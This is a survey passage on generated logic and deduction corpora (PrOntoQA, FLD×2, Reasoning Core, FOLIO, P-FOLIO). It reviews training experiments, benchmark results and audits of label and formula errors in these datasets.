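Each problem starts from a random chain of three to ten concepts. The concept names are invented, as in "Every wumpus is an impus", so that a model can't answer from general knowledge. The program picks a starting concept, moves up the chain, and writes the steps as a proof that uses only modus ponens. The proof's depth, meaning the number of rule applications, is 1, 3 or 5. The question asks whether a statement such as "Alex is hot" is true or false.

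In the first version, the property in the question appeared in exactly one premise, either as "Every such-and-such is hot" or as "Every such-and-such is not hot", so the presence or absence of "not" gave away the answer. InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, got almost every label right on these problems. Saparov and He then added a distractor that assigns the opposite property to an unrelated concept. With both "hot" and "not hot" in the text, the model has to work out which one applies to Alex.

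Saparov and He translated each sentence of InstructGPT's answers back into logic and checked the steps. On five-step problems with invented words, 93.2% of the model's steps were valid under the rule it was supposed to use. But when the premises appeared in the reverse of the order needed for the proof, only 54.5% of its proofs were correct. Most failed proofs first went wrong at a step that was valid but led away from the goal. In one problem, the model correctly derived "Alex is a dumpus" but didn't use the premise that dumpuses are not hot. It wrote instead that Alex is a vumpus, which was also true, and continued up the chain until it concluded that Alex is feisty and answered "True".

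With real concepts and true premises, accuracy didn't fall from three steps to five, because the model could skip some steps using background knowledge. Saparov and He also tried prompts whose examples included a wrong branch and the recovery from it. This barely changed the share of correct proofs, which was 55%.

A 2023 extension, PrOntoQA-OOD, keeps the invented concepts and adds control over the inference rules, the depth and width of the proofs, and the way rules combine, so test problems can differ in structure from the examples in the prompt. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M et al., 2025) summarizes this line of work as finding that models handle compositional proofs, which combine several rules, well but are unreliable on unfamiliar inference rules. These findings come from prompting, and training on the same problems could have a different effect.

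### Learning to search with almost unlimited data

InstructGPT's wrong turns are failures of search, which means finding the step that leads to the goal when several valid steps are available. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) asked whether training could teach models to search. They trained small transformers from scratch and generated new problems continuously, so the models never ran out of data.

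Each problem is a graph whose points are statements and whose arrows are rules with a single condition. A proof is a path from a starting statement to a goal. Suppose Charlie is blue, and the rules lead from blue to kind to young and also from blue to rough to green. To prove that Charlie is young, the model must choose "kind" over "rough" as the next step, and it can only tell them apart by looking two steps ahead. Saparov and colleagues call this number of steps the lookahead. If "rough" led nowhere, the lookahead would be 1, because the model could immediately rule it out as a dead end.

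The choice of graphs had a large effect. Ordinary random graphs usually have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and among graphs with 41 points, a lookahead above 6 almost never occurs. A model trained on 883 million problems of this kind still did poorly at a lookahead of 5. Saparov and colleagues therefore designed a distribution in which all lookaheads up to 20 are equally common. They also added arrows and points to prevent shortcuts. Without these, for instance, the starting statement would be the only one with no arrow leading to it.

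The model trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three kinds of graph tested: balanced, random, and star-shaped ones with several chains running out from the start. BERT had failed this sort of test on SimpleLogic, though the comparison isn't quite fair, because SimpleLogic's rules can have several conditions, which make its proofs branch. Still, the result shows that a model can learn a general method from generated problems if the generator leaves few shortcuts to exploit. However, a model trained on lookaheads up to 12 could handle only 13 and 14 beyond that range.

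Saparov and colleagues also found that the successful models store, for every statement, the set of statements reachable from it. Each layer merges these sets, so the distance covered can double with every layer, whereas the handwritten BERT advances only one step per layer.

More data from the right distribution therefore solved the shortcut problem, but models still struggled to learn the task on larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues trained 8-layer models from 14 random starting points for each maximum graph size. After 236 million examples, the share that had learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. They then kept the graphs at 31 points and made the models larger. The larger models reached a mediocre solution sooner, but they weren't consistently quicker to find the correct one. The results were similar when the arrows were written as English sentences such as "If Alex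 is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus".

Letting the model write out its search helped only partly. The model predicted the next move from a record of a depth-first search, which follows one branch until it fails and then backs up. Three layers were enough for every graph size Saparov and colleagues tried, but larger graphs were still harder to learn. Larger models needed fewer examples, but each example took so much more computation that the advantage disappeared.

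*Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) suggests something similar, although its models learned the connections from training examples instead of reading them in the prompt. On the harder types of graph, adding data helped more than increasing model size.

### Small models, missing steps, or something deeper

One objection to these results is that the models were small. BERT-base has about 110 million parameters, and the search models were far smaller. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models might learn to search, or that a curriculum of gradually harder problems might help.

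Roy and colleagues tested newer models on problems in the style of SimpleLogic, with depths up to 11. Without special training, GPT-5 got everything right, even after they replaced the adjectives with strings of random characters. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 93% with ordinary words but only about 65% with random strings. So language models can solve these problems, but this doesn't show whether GPT-5 would learn deduction from one sampler's labels, since it didn't train on them. The results were less encouraging for the models that Roy and colleagues fine-tuned on problems up to depth 7. Qwen3-1.7B, about fifteen times the size of BERT-base, scored 73% with ordinary words and 53% with random strings. Even with ordinary words, its scores ranked true hypotheses above false ones no better than chance. Roy and colleagues changed the depth and the vocabulary but didn't change the sampler, as the most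 damaging test in the SimpleLogic study did.

Another reply is that the training target was at fault, since BERT saw only labels. ProofWriter's success with one-step training supports this, as do the results of *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (Pan, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024). In that study, transformers were trained on written-out solutions to satisfiability problems, where the task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false makes a formula true. The models generalized well to problems from other distributions that were no larger than those in training, but much less well to larger problems.

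Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that in an idealized setting, a two-layer transformer trained on a carefully constructed set of depth-first searches, written out step by step, learns the procedure and applies it to new graphs. They also showed that a transformer with k layers (three or more) can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, or 33 steps for 8 layers. This agrees with the doubling that Saparov and colleagues found inside their trained models. The proof about learning depends on highly symmetric training data and doesn't imply that ordinary training will find the same solution on large, messy graphs.

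Training on written steps doesn't guarantee transfer either. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found in controlled experiments that step-by-step reasoning became brittle when the task, length or format differed from the training data. With reinforcement learning, the model doesn't copy written steps. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a transformer trained this way on chains of at most four steps solved every test chain of up to eleven steps.

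The evidence suggests that label-only training explains much of the failure to transfer between samplers, but much less of the difficulty with larger problems. Big models trained to reason at length also had that difficulty. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested two such models on a well-known set of graph problems. DeepSeek R1 found a correct path 96% of the time, and OpenAI's o3-mini 99%. These graphs look large but have an average lookahead below 2. On new graphs with much greater lookaheads, accuracy collapsed. When Rameshkumar and colleagues rewrote the same graphs as proofs in English and asked only for the next step, the decline began earlier, at lookaheads between about 10 and 64. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, the full o3 model chose the next step about as well as random guessing.

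The models rarely reached their output limit. The researchers read R1's reasoning in 20 cases where it wrongly concluded that no path existed, and in 15 of them it had overlooked a connection stated in the prompt. Accuracy also fell on very long chains with no branches, where the model only has to find each next link in a shuffled list. When the links were listed in path order, all the models were nearly perfect.

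## FLD×2: a training corpus designed from the rules of logic

Almost every inference step in ProofWriter and SimpleLogic problems applies an if-then rule to facts that meet its conditions. A model could learn that step perfectly and still be unable to use a contrapositive or reason from an "or" statement. Logic has infinitely many valid rules, so a corpus can't cover them one by one. Formal Logic Deduction (FLD), the 2023 corpus from Morishita and colleagues, instead uses a small set of rules from which all the others can be derived. Its 2024 successor, FLD×2, adds variety, and its makers used it to test whether training on generated logic problems improves large language models' performance on ordinary benchmarks.

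### Building every rule from a few

Morishita and colleagues call their 13 basic inference rules "the axioms". One of them is modus ponens, and another infers F from "F and G". By a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1930, known as completeness, multistep proofs built from such a set can reproduce any valid rule of first-order logic. Take the rule that combines "If Charlie is blue, he is kind" and "If Charlie is kind, he is young" into "If Charlie is blue, he is young". Basic rules can do the same job in four steps:

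1. Suppose that Charlie is blue.
2. By modus ponens, he is kind.
3. By modus ponens again, he is young.
4. Drop the supposition: if Charlie is blue, he is young.

The theorem guarantees that a derivation exists, but not that it is short or that a model trained on the pieces will find it.

To test the idea, Morishita and colleagues generated three versions of FLD with different rules: the axioms, the if-then rules of RuleTaker, and the hand-picked rules of an earlier corpus for critical thinking. They trained T5-base to write proofs one step at a time on 30,000 examples from one corpus. They then gave it 300 examples from another corpus, so that it could adjust to the size of that corpus's steps, and tested it there. These are the percentages of problems with both a correct answer and a correct proof:

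| Tested on | No earlier training | RuleTaker | If-then rules | Critical thinking | Axioms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If-then rules | 58.4 | 66.7 | 82.2 | 67.3 | 80.7 |
| Critical thinking | 71.9 | 77.7 | 87.8 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Axioms | 54.7 | 54.5 | 67.9 | 63.7 | 79.1 |
| Average of six tests | 62.6 | 78.5 | 77.1 | 74.4 | 81.3 |

The model trained on the axioms came within two points of the specialist on each of the other two rule sets, while those specialists did much worse on the axioms. Training on RuleTaker did not help on the axioms. RuleTaker's average is higher than this result would suggest because three of the six tests come from its own family of datasets. The critical-thinking corpus is at a disadvantage because its problems have only one step. The comparison between the axioms and the if-then rules is the best controlled, since the two corpora share a generator and a range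 of depths.

However, having more rules made deep proofs much harder. Depth here means proof-tree depth, and breaking up an "and" counts as a step, which it doesn't in ProofWriter. With if-then rules, a model trained up to depth 3 still proved 36.1% of the depth-8 problems. With the axioms, a model trained to the same depth proved 18.9% of depth-3 problems and 1.4% of depth-4 problems, and training up to depth 8 raised these only to 23.7% and 7.5%. Morishita and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible proof trees, which is very roughly A^d when a prover has A rules to choose from at each of d levels. With eight levels, two rules give 256 trees and ten rules give 100 million. They also say the prover has to reproduce one particular reference proof, so some of the failures may have been valid proofs of another shape.

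The advantage of the axioms also disappeared on text written by people. EntailmentBank is a set of science explanations that people arranged into proof trees, with looser steps than formal logic allows. On its easiest task, T5-large scored 36.8% without logic training, 39.4% after training on RuleTaker and 39.2% after training on FLD. On the two harder tasks, both corpora also gave small gains, with almost no difference between them. Morishita and colleagues suspect that one loose human step corresponds to many axiom steps, which their model couldn't chain.

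FLD was also hard for the large models of 2023. GPT-4, with ten solved examples in its prompt, labelled 52.4% of the problems correctly and gave a correct proof for 12.8%. Reasoning models have since done much better. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 correctly labelled 92.5% of FLD problems with up to 3 steps and 76.5% of those with 16 to 19 steps.

### Four design principles

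For FLD×2, Morishita and colleagues set out four principles for what a logic corpus should contain.

The first is arbitrary content. If every training example of modus ponens were about the Earth, a learner could infer a rule that works only for sentences containing the word "Earth", and nothing in the data would contradict it. FLD×2 therefore fills its formulas with random content from about 100,000 words, so a problem might be about an unfamiliar "Foo star".

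The second is to show when a conclusion does not follow. In preliminary experiments, models that had learned to derive H from "F and G" and "if F and G, then H" often also derived H when the text stated only F. FLD×2 adds up to 20 distractors per problem, many of them near misses of this kind.

The third principle is that proofs should use the axioms and vary in length, from one to eight steps in FLD×2. Because models are bad at long proofs, the corpus also includes ready-made rules that could be derived from the axioms, for a total of about 50 rules. One is De Morgan's law, which turns "Charlie is not both blue and big" into "Charlie is not blue, or he is not big". These extra rules save steps, and can also allow a shorter proof than the one the generator constructed.

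The last is varied wording. "If F, then G", "F leads to G" and "F results in G" can all express the same formula, and a model that has seen only one of them may not respond to the others.

Morishita and colleagues included PARARULE-Plus in their comparison. This 2022 corpus by Bao and colleagues extends a variant of RuleTaker with more samples and more reasoning steps.

| | RuleTaker | PARARULE-Plus | FLD | FLD×2 |
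|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | up to 100 | up to 100 | about 15,000 | about 100,000 |
| Distractors | random | random | random | near misses |
| Inference rules | 2 | 2 | 13 | about 50 |
| Steps | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–8 | 1–8 |
| Wordings per formula | a few | a few | 10–100 | 10–100, with more templates |

FLD×2 differs less from FLD than it appears to in the table, because some of FLD's distractors already had the same form as a real premise. If "A and B lead to C" was a premise, "A and C lead to B" could be a distractor.

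### From formula tree to English

Unlike RuleTaker's program, the FLD generators build the proof first, which lets them choose its rules and its depth.

The program begins with one randomly chosen rule, such as modus ponens. The conclusion, G, is the root of a tree, and the premises, F and "if F then G", are its leaves. The program then extends the tree forward by choosing a rule that can take the root as a premise. For example, the rule that joins two statements with "and" combines G with a new leaf, H, into a new root, "G and H". The program repeats this step until the tree is deep enough.

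Next the program extends the tree backward to add branches. It picks a leaf and a rule whose conclusion matches that leaf. For example, the rule that breaks up an "and" can derive F from "F and K", so "F and K" replaces F as a leaf. The finished tree has three leaves and takes three steps to prove "G and H". The program can also replace a single letter with a compound such as "not A, and B" without changing the shape of the proof.

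After adding distractors, the program picks a template for each formula. Templates nest: the one for "if F and K, then G" has a slot for "F and K", which has several templates of its own, with further slots for synonyms of "occur" and "cause". A few hand-written patterns therefore produce dozens of sentences for one formula. Random words go in last. If the letters F, K, G and H become an earthquake, a strike, a harvest and a parade, the model might read:

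- Fact 1: Both the earthquake and the strike happen.
- Fact 2: The earthquake leads to the harvest.
- Fact 3: The parade takes place.
- Fact 4: The earthquake and the flood bring about the harvest.
- Hypothesis: The harvest occurs and also the parade occurs.

The target text gives the three steps (the earthquake happens, so the harvest occurs, so the harvest and the parade both occur) and the label "proved". Fact 4 is a distractor. A third of the problems are labelled "disproved" and another third "unknown". The proof for an "unknown" problem is just the word "None".

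### Training Llama on logic

Morishita and colleagues call their procedure Additional Logic Training. They applied it to the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, Meta's 2024 model family. Both were base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. They trained each model for one pass over 100,000 problems, about 100 million tokens in all, compared with the more than 15 trillion tokens used in pretraining. They then tested the models on 31 benchmarks of logic, mathematics, programming, everyday inference and general knowledge. Most prompts contained five solved examples.

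These are the average scores over all benchmarks and in two of the categories:

| Further training | 8B, all | 8B, logic | 8B, maths | 70B, all | 70B, logic | 70B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9 | 42.8 | 39.6 | 60.0 | 57.4 | 60.0 |
| PARARULE-Plus | 48.1 | 43.7 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 57.7 | 59.8 |
| RuleTaker | 50.1 | 46.8 | 42.4 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 62.1 |
| FLD | 51.9 | 51.6 | 43.4 | 64.2 | 65.7 | 63.6 |
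| FLD×2 | 52.0 | 52.2 | 43.2 | 64.4 | 66.1 | 63.3 |

The effect is large for such a short training run. With FLD×2, the 70B model gained 8.7 points on logic, 6.2 on programming and 3.3 on mathematics. Its score on AbductionRules, a test of finding missing premises, rose from 84.0 to 95.7, although the corpus contains only deduction. The model gained 2.4 points on natural language inference, where a reader must supply unstated premises, and 0.8 on the group of science, reading and commonsense questions. Some of the remaining errors in that last group had little to do with deduction. For example, one question asks which feature of a beaver matters least for building a home in water, and there is a reasonable argument for every option.

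Although FLD×2 has nearly four times as many rules as FLD, more than six times as many words and sharper distractors, training on it instead of FLD raised the average score by only 0.1 points for the 8B model and 0.2 points for the 70B model. Mathematics scores were slightly lower at both sizes. RuleTaker, which has two rules and a tiny vocabulary, produced more than half of the full gain.

The design principles don't explain why PARARULE-Plus helped less than RuleTaker. The two corpora match on every row of the design table, but RuleTaker raised the 8B model's score by 2.2 points and PARARULE-Plus raised it by 0.2. Some other property must account for this difference, which is as large as the one between RuleTaker and FLD×2.

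### What the ablations show

Morishita and colleagues also removed one feature of FLD×2 at a time and retrained the 8B model:

| Corpus | All benchmarks | Logic | Science, reading and commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLD×2 | 52.0 | 52.2 | 61.5 |
| Only 100 words | 51.4 | 52.2 | 59.4 |
| No distractors | 50.6 | 49.9 | 59.3 |
| Only 2 rules | 50.7 | 50.4 | 59.4 |
| Only 1 step | 51.1 | 51.5 | 59.5 |
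| One wording per formula | 51.3 | 52.2 | 59.5 |

The FLD×2 paper's conclusion that each principle is indispensable is too strong. Each ablation reduces a feature to its minimum, so it can't show that FLD×2's level of that feature is better than FLD's. A small vocabulary or a fixed wording also made no difference to the logic score. Varied wording hardly mattered in the 2023 experiments either, but distractors did. A model trained without distractors proved 56.7% of the problems that contained them, compared with 66.8% for a model trained with them.

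In the last column, the score fell by about two points whichever feature was missing, to below the untrained model's 60.7. Training on RuleTaker, which is poorer than FLD×2 in every respect, caused no such drop, so this looks more like a difference between the batches of runs than an effect of five unrelated features. It accounts for roughly half a point of every decline in the overall average, and so for most of the apparent harm from a small vocabulary or fixed wording. The evidence that distractors and a wide range of rules help is stronger, since removing either one lowered the logic score by about two points.

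The most surprising result is that Llama kept about three quarters of the overall gain when trained on the single-step corpus, which has no proofs longer than one step. Little of what it learned from FLD×2 therefore seems to have been how to build long proofs.

### Forgetting

Training on a corpus full of invented facts might damage what a model knows about the world. To guard against this, Morishita and colleagues used Recall Adam, an optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights) that penalizes moving the weights far from their pretrained values. They report that models trained without it ended up worse than before training, and they call such protection critically important.

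The published comparison covers only PARARULE-Plus, the corpus that produced almost no gain. With an ordinary optimizer, the 8B model's average fell from 47.9 to 43.5, and the 70B model's from 60.0 to 58.8. Training on generated logic with an ordinary optimizer can therefore lower scores, but the results don't show what would have happened with FLD×2.

The 8B model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, went from 65.3 to 64.9, and its score on the science, reading and commonsense group rose slightly. This also does not fit the explanation that false facts pushed out true ones. Its mathematics score fell from 39.6 to 29.1. The largest drop was on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, where its score fell from 36.5 to 6.3 when it had to write out its reasoning without any solved examples. The model seems to have kept its knowledge but lost some of its ability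 to work through an unfamiliar question in writing.

### Better reasoning or better answering

The gains are open to a similar doubt. A base model may answer a question correctly but be marked wrong because its answer is not in the form the scoring program requires. Training on 100,000 problems that each end in a definite label could correct the form of its answers without improving its reasoning.

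Results on BIG-Bench Hard suggest that this accounts for part of the gain. FLD×2 raised the 70B model's score from 82.1 to 83.6 when the prompt included three worked solutions, and from 50.1 to 60.8 when it included none. The tasks were the same, so most of the second gain probably came from learning something that worked examples would have supplied.

The weaker corpora are a partial control, because they set the same task of proving or refuting a hypothesis and the models trained on them for equally long. PARARULE-Plus still helped less than FLD, which it shouldn't have if practice at answering were enough. The 4.8-point gap between RuleTaker and FLD on the 8B model's logic benchmarks is therefore good evidence that the content of the problems matters. The control is weaker for the gain over the untrained model, because the corpora also differ in how they phrase their labels and proofs.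 A better control would be a model trained on the same number of ordinary questions and answers, or one that had already learned to follow instructions.

### Instruction-tuned models and puzzle solutions

In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) started from the instruction-tuned models Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Their deduction data consists of solvable satisfiability puzzles, for which the model must find a solution. They made separate datasets for induction (continuing a number sequence) and abduction (working backward from a goal). Two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-30B, generated the solutions, answering each of about 3,400 deduction puzzles five times.

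Cao and colleagues trained models in four ways: updating all the weights, updating a small add-on to them, inserting new layers, and adding parallel "expert" networks. They tested the trained models on five tasks in ordinary language, including detective stories and fact-checking. In the best deduction settings, the average score rose from 55.41 to 58.70 for Llama and from 68.42 to 70.97 for Qwen.

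Those are the best of eight settings for each model. Ten of the 16 deduction settings made the model worse. Updating all the weights, the method closest to Additional Logic Training, helped in one case out of four. The headline gain of 14.60 points followed training on abduction and comes from a single task, judging explanations of what a pronoun refers to. The same task accounts for about two of the 3.3 points in Llama's best deduction result.

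Llama-3.3-70B solved only 33% of the deduction puzzles in the test set, and Cao and colleagues did not remove its wrong solutions from the training data. Yet the smaller Llama got its best deduction result from training on these solutions rather than those of Qwen3-30B, which solved 82%. Cao and colleagues suggest that a student learns more easily from a teacher of its own family. If so, part of what the student learns is the teacher's style of working rather than valid deduction, which a proof built by a program would supply.

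### Symbolic data in pretraining

Logic problems can also be introduced much earlier in training. In *Reasoning Core*, Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026) built a collection of generators for first-order logic, planning, grammars, cause and effect, and equations, and used external solvers to check the answers. They trained a 56-million-parameter model from scratch on 500 million tokens of natural or general synthetic text, plus between 0 and 500 million symbolic tokens. They also added the same data to the instruction tuning of a 68-million-parameter model.

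Models this small rarely answer hard questions correctly, so Lacombe and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the right answer on 15 reasoning tasks. Adding symbolic data improved this measure with all three text corpora and slightly improved prediction of the original kind of text. The best mixture was about one third symbolic. However, the symbolic tokens were added to the text tokens rather than replacing them, so models with more symbolic data also trained for longer.

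Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, a second paper on the collection, removed this problem. They kept the number of updates fixed and let symbolic problems from 50 generators replace 20% of the training tokens. The other 80% mixed web text with instructions and worked reasoning, so even the comparison model had practice at answering questions. With SmolLM3-3B-Base, a three-billion-parameter model, the results over five runs were:

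| Test | No symbolic data | Reasoning Core |
|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 33.1 | 41.7 |
| LogiQA (logic exam questions) | 46.8 | 47.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 50.7 | 51.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, algorithmic tasks | 43.6 | 45.3 |

Only the gain on DROP is large compared with the variation between runs. DROP questions have short answers, as do the generated problems, so the gain could partly reflect a habit of brevity. Sileo and colleagues tested for this by measuring how well the model still predicted long answers, and found no loss. This rules out a general shift towards short answers, but the model could still have learned to be brief on questions that need short answers. The gain on LogiQA, the result most relevant to logic, is only one point. Logic is also only part of the collection, so the experiment can't isolate its contribution.

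A program that generates problems can store wrong answers unless someone has made it check them. Sileo and colleagues also audited two rival collections and confirmed serious defects in 13 of the 105 generators in one and in nine generators in the other. In one number puzzle, the program filled a grid and then drew the "greater than" and "less than" signs at random. With the usual four signs, the stored solution satisfied all of them only one time in 16.

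They also compared training on short answers with training on written-out solutions, using two tasks: parsing sentences and finding paths through graphs. The solutions were correct transcripts of standard algorithms. Models trained on them did consistently worse than models trained on the answer alone, even when the researchers shortened the transcripts or matched the training budgets. ProofWriter's results with one-step training had suggested the opposite. This may be because a proof step states something that follows from the premises, while much of a search transcript only records where the algorithm has been.

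## FOLIO and prover-built stories in natural English

In most of the corpora described so far, a program worked out the logic first and templates turned it into English. For *FOLIO* (Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), students and researchers trained in logic instead wrote the premises and conclusions in natural English. They also labelled each conclusion and added a first-order formula for every sentence so that a prover could check the labels.

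### How people wrote FOLIO

FOLIO consists of stories, each a set of premises with several conclusions to judge. For 304 of the 487 stories, the writers opened random Wikipedia pages to find a topic and made up the premises themselves. Long arguments are hard to invent this way, so a program supplied the logic for the other 183. It chained syllogisms, which are two-premise arguments such as "All M are P; all S are M; therefore all S are P", and mixed in "and", "or" and "if". The writers then replaced the letters with people and things from real life, which makes this part of FOLIO a form of symbolic augmentation with human writers in place of templates.

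One of the Wikipedia stories is about wild turkeys (slightly shortened here):

| Premise | Formula |
|---|---|
| Wild turkeys come in six types: Eastern, Osceola, Gould's, Merriam's, Rio Grande and Ocellated. | for all x, if WildTurkey(x), then Eastern(x) or Osceola(x) or Goulds(x) or Merriams(x) or RioGrande(x) or Ocellated(x) |
| Tom is not an Eastern wild turkey. | not Eastern(tom) |
| Tom is not an Osceola wild turkey. | not Osceola(tom) |
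| Tom is not a Gould's wild turkey. | not Goulds(tom) |
| Tom is neither a Merriam's nor a Rio Grande wild turkey. | not Merriams(tom) and not RioGrande(tom) |
| Tom is a wild turkey. | WildTurkey(tom) |

The conclusion "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" is true because the premises rule out the other five types. "Tom is an Eastern wild turkey" is false, and "Joey is a wild turkey" is unknown. Any reader would infer from the story's first sentence that an Eastern wild turkey is a wild turkey, but a prover couldn't, because the sentence's formula implies only that every wild turkey belongs to one of the six types. None of the three labels depends on this inference, but the label of another conclusion easily could.

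Reviewers then checked the English and the formulas separately. They found factual errors or bias in 39.2% of the stories and rewrote them. They also added premises that people take for granted, such as that if A is inside B and B is inside C, then A is inside C. Finally, a prover tested whether the labels followed from the formulas. Depth in FOLIO seems to mean the number of premises a conclusion needs, not the number of inference steps. Most Wikipedia conclusions need one to five premises, and most template-based conclusions need five to eight.

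All this took 980 hours for 1,430 problems, or about 41 minutes each. The 1,001 problems in the training split come from only about 340 sets of premises, because each set has several conclusions. At the same pace, writing as many problems as Llama was trained on with FLD×2 would take almost 70,000 hours, which is why augmentation is attractive here.

The early models also didn't learn very much from a thousand examples. RoBERTa-large reached 62.1% after fine-tuning, compared with 38.5% for always choosing the most common label and 96.0% for computer science students who knew first-order logic. It did slightly better on the template-based stories than on the Wikipedia ones. GPT-4, without fine-tuning, scored only 53.1% on the template-based stories but 75.4% on the Wikipedia ones. Schoelkopf and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa had learned some of the templates' patterns, and that GPT-4 had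 been trained on texts that resemble the Wikipedia stories.

### Wrong formulas and wrong labels

FOLIO's formulas are also used to train and test models that translate English into logic. Its roughly 2,000 sentence pairs are too few for training, so Yang, Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4 write 34,000 more (*Harnessing the Power of Large Language Models for Natural Language to First-Order Logic*, 2023). The resulting dataset, MALLS, pairs single sentences with their formulas. It has no hypotheses or entailment labels, so it can be used to train models in translation but not deduction.

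The program behind MALLS counted words and phrases and prompted GPT-4 to avoid those it had overused. A parser removed malformed formulas, and a crude filter removed those whose terms hardly appeared in the sentence. Nobody rigorously checked the formulas' meanings, and Yang and colleagues recommend treating them as "silver" labels, good enough for training but not for evaluation. In *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs*, Vossel, Mossakowski and Gehrke (2025) found that models trained on MALLS and another dataset, Willow, could also translate FOLIO without training on it.

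Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, had two reviewers with a background in logic go through FOLIO's validation split and the first 100 items of the MALLS test set, which the dataset's makers had declared human-checked:

| | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Items reviewed | 275 | 100 |
| Wrong formulas | 117 (42.5%) | 42 (42%) |
| – faulty syntax | 29 | 3 |
| – wrong meaning | 88 | 39 |
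| Ambiguous sentences | 49 (17.8%) | 51 (51%) |

The FOLIO percentage overstates the error rate per sentence. Its 275 items are 202 single conclusions and 73 whole stories of about six sentences each, and a story counts as wrong if even one sentence has a wrong formula. If each faulty story has only one such sentence, about 18% of FOLIO's sentences have a wrong formula. MALLS items are single sentences, so its 42% is already a rate per sentence.

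A common error reverses an implication. One MALLS sentence states that a vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities. Its original formula means that if a vacation is relaxing, it has beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities. A prover using this formula couldn't conclude that a vacation with both is relaxing, but it would conclude that a relaxing vacation spent at home had beautiful scenery.

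Many of FOLIO's errors are more mundane. In one story about a school club, a formula misspells "bonnie" as "bonne", so a prover treats them as two different people. A conclusion in the same story, that Bonnie often performs in talent shows, uses the predicate "Perform" where the premises use "PerformOftenIn", so no proof could connect the two. The conclusion's label, Unknown, happens to be correct despite the faulty formula.

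FOLIO's labels also have errors, but fewer than its formulas do. Brunello and colleagues corrected the labels of 17 conclusions, or 8.4% of them. When they ran a solver on the original formulas, its answer differed from the stated label 18% of the time.

This is hard to reconcile with FOLIO's own prover check. Ansari and Liza found an even larger mismatch among the FOLIO problems that come with human-written proofs. Of 763 problems labelled True or False whose formulas they could parse, 354 had premises that didn't support the label. They left out problems labelled Unknown, which explains some, but not all, of why their figure is higher than the other audit's. A broken formula usually makes a solver return Unknown, so it would still agree with the label on those problems.

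Measured translation accuracy on FOLIO rose with the corrected formulas, from 50.9% to 74.2% for Gemma 4 31B, from 48.4% to 61.5% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 47.5% to 58.5% for Qwen3-30B. Gemma's lead over GPT-4o-mini grew from 2.5 points to 12.7. Part of the rise may come from the prompt, because the models also received a corrected list of predicates to use.

These 11 to 23 points are not an error in FOLIO's reasoning scores, which depend on the labels. Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong, and a model that makes a mistake is equally likely to give either of the two wrong answers. If its true accuracy is a, its measured accuracy is

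(1 − e)a + e(1 − a)/2 = e/2 + (1 − 1.5e)a.

With e at 8.4%, a perfect reasoner would score 91.6%, and a real gain of 5 points would appear as 4.4. This distortion is mild if the errors are random, but some FOLIO labels are right only if the reader supplies background knowledge that the premises leave out. A model fine-tuned on FOLIO could learn when its writers expected this and match their labels, while a model trained on a prover's strict labels would be marked wrong on the same problems. The old labels may therefore overstate the benefit of training on FOLIO itself and understate transfer from generated data. The students' score of 96% on the test split also suggests that people who know logic made some of the same mistakes as the writers, unless that split has fewer label errors than the validation split.

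### Human-written proofs

FOLIO gives labels and formulas but no derivations. For *P-FOLIO*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2024) had six people with a background in logic write proofs for FOLIO. Each step uses one or two premises or earlier steps, states a conclusion in English, and names the inference rule. The proofs have up to 20 steps, and 26% have more than five.

The annotators weren't allowed to argue by cases, which makes some proofs roundabout. One story states that the LaLaurie House is either a creepy haunted house or a terrifying Halloween building, and that every terrifying Halloween building is a creepy haunted house. Going through the two cases would show directly that the house is a creepy haunted house. The annotator instead derived that it is "a creepy haunted house or a creepy haunted house", then simplified.

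Proofs of up to five steps took five minutes on average, and longer ones took an hour. The 370 or so long proofs alone would therefore have cost about 370 hours. The annotators also checked each other's work in pairs, but some invalid steps got through. Ansari and Liza looked closely at 39 steps that seemed not to follow even from all the premises, and judged 21 of them to be real reasoning errors. In one, a premise denies that a Harry Styles song is both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century. The annotator concluded that the song is neither. (It is indeed not from the 12th century, but that doesn't follow from the premise.)

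Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on FOLIO with and without the proofs, then tested it on FOLIO and on three datasets from elsewhere: Birds-Electricity, PrOntoQA and the deduction task from bAbI, a 2015 collection of toy reading exercises. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Test | Labels only, untrained | Labels only, trained | With proofs, untrained | With proofs, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
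| FOLIO | 52.1 | 70.2 | 54.1 | 76.3 |
| Birds-Electricity | 54.8 | 60.8 | 57.5 | 66.7 |
| PrOntoQA | 63.1 | 76.1 | 64.9 | 80.6 |
| bAbI deduction | 72.1 | 85.1 | 75.7 | 87.9 |

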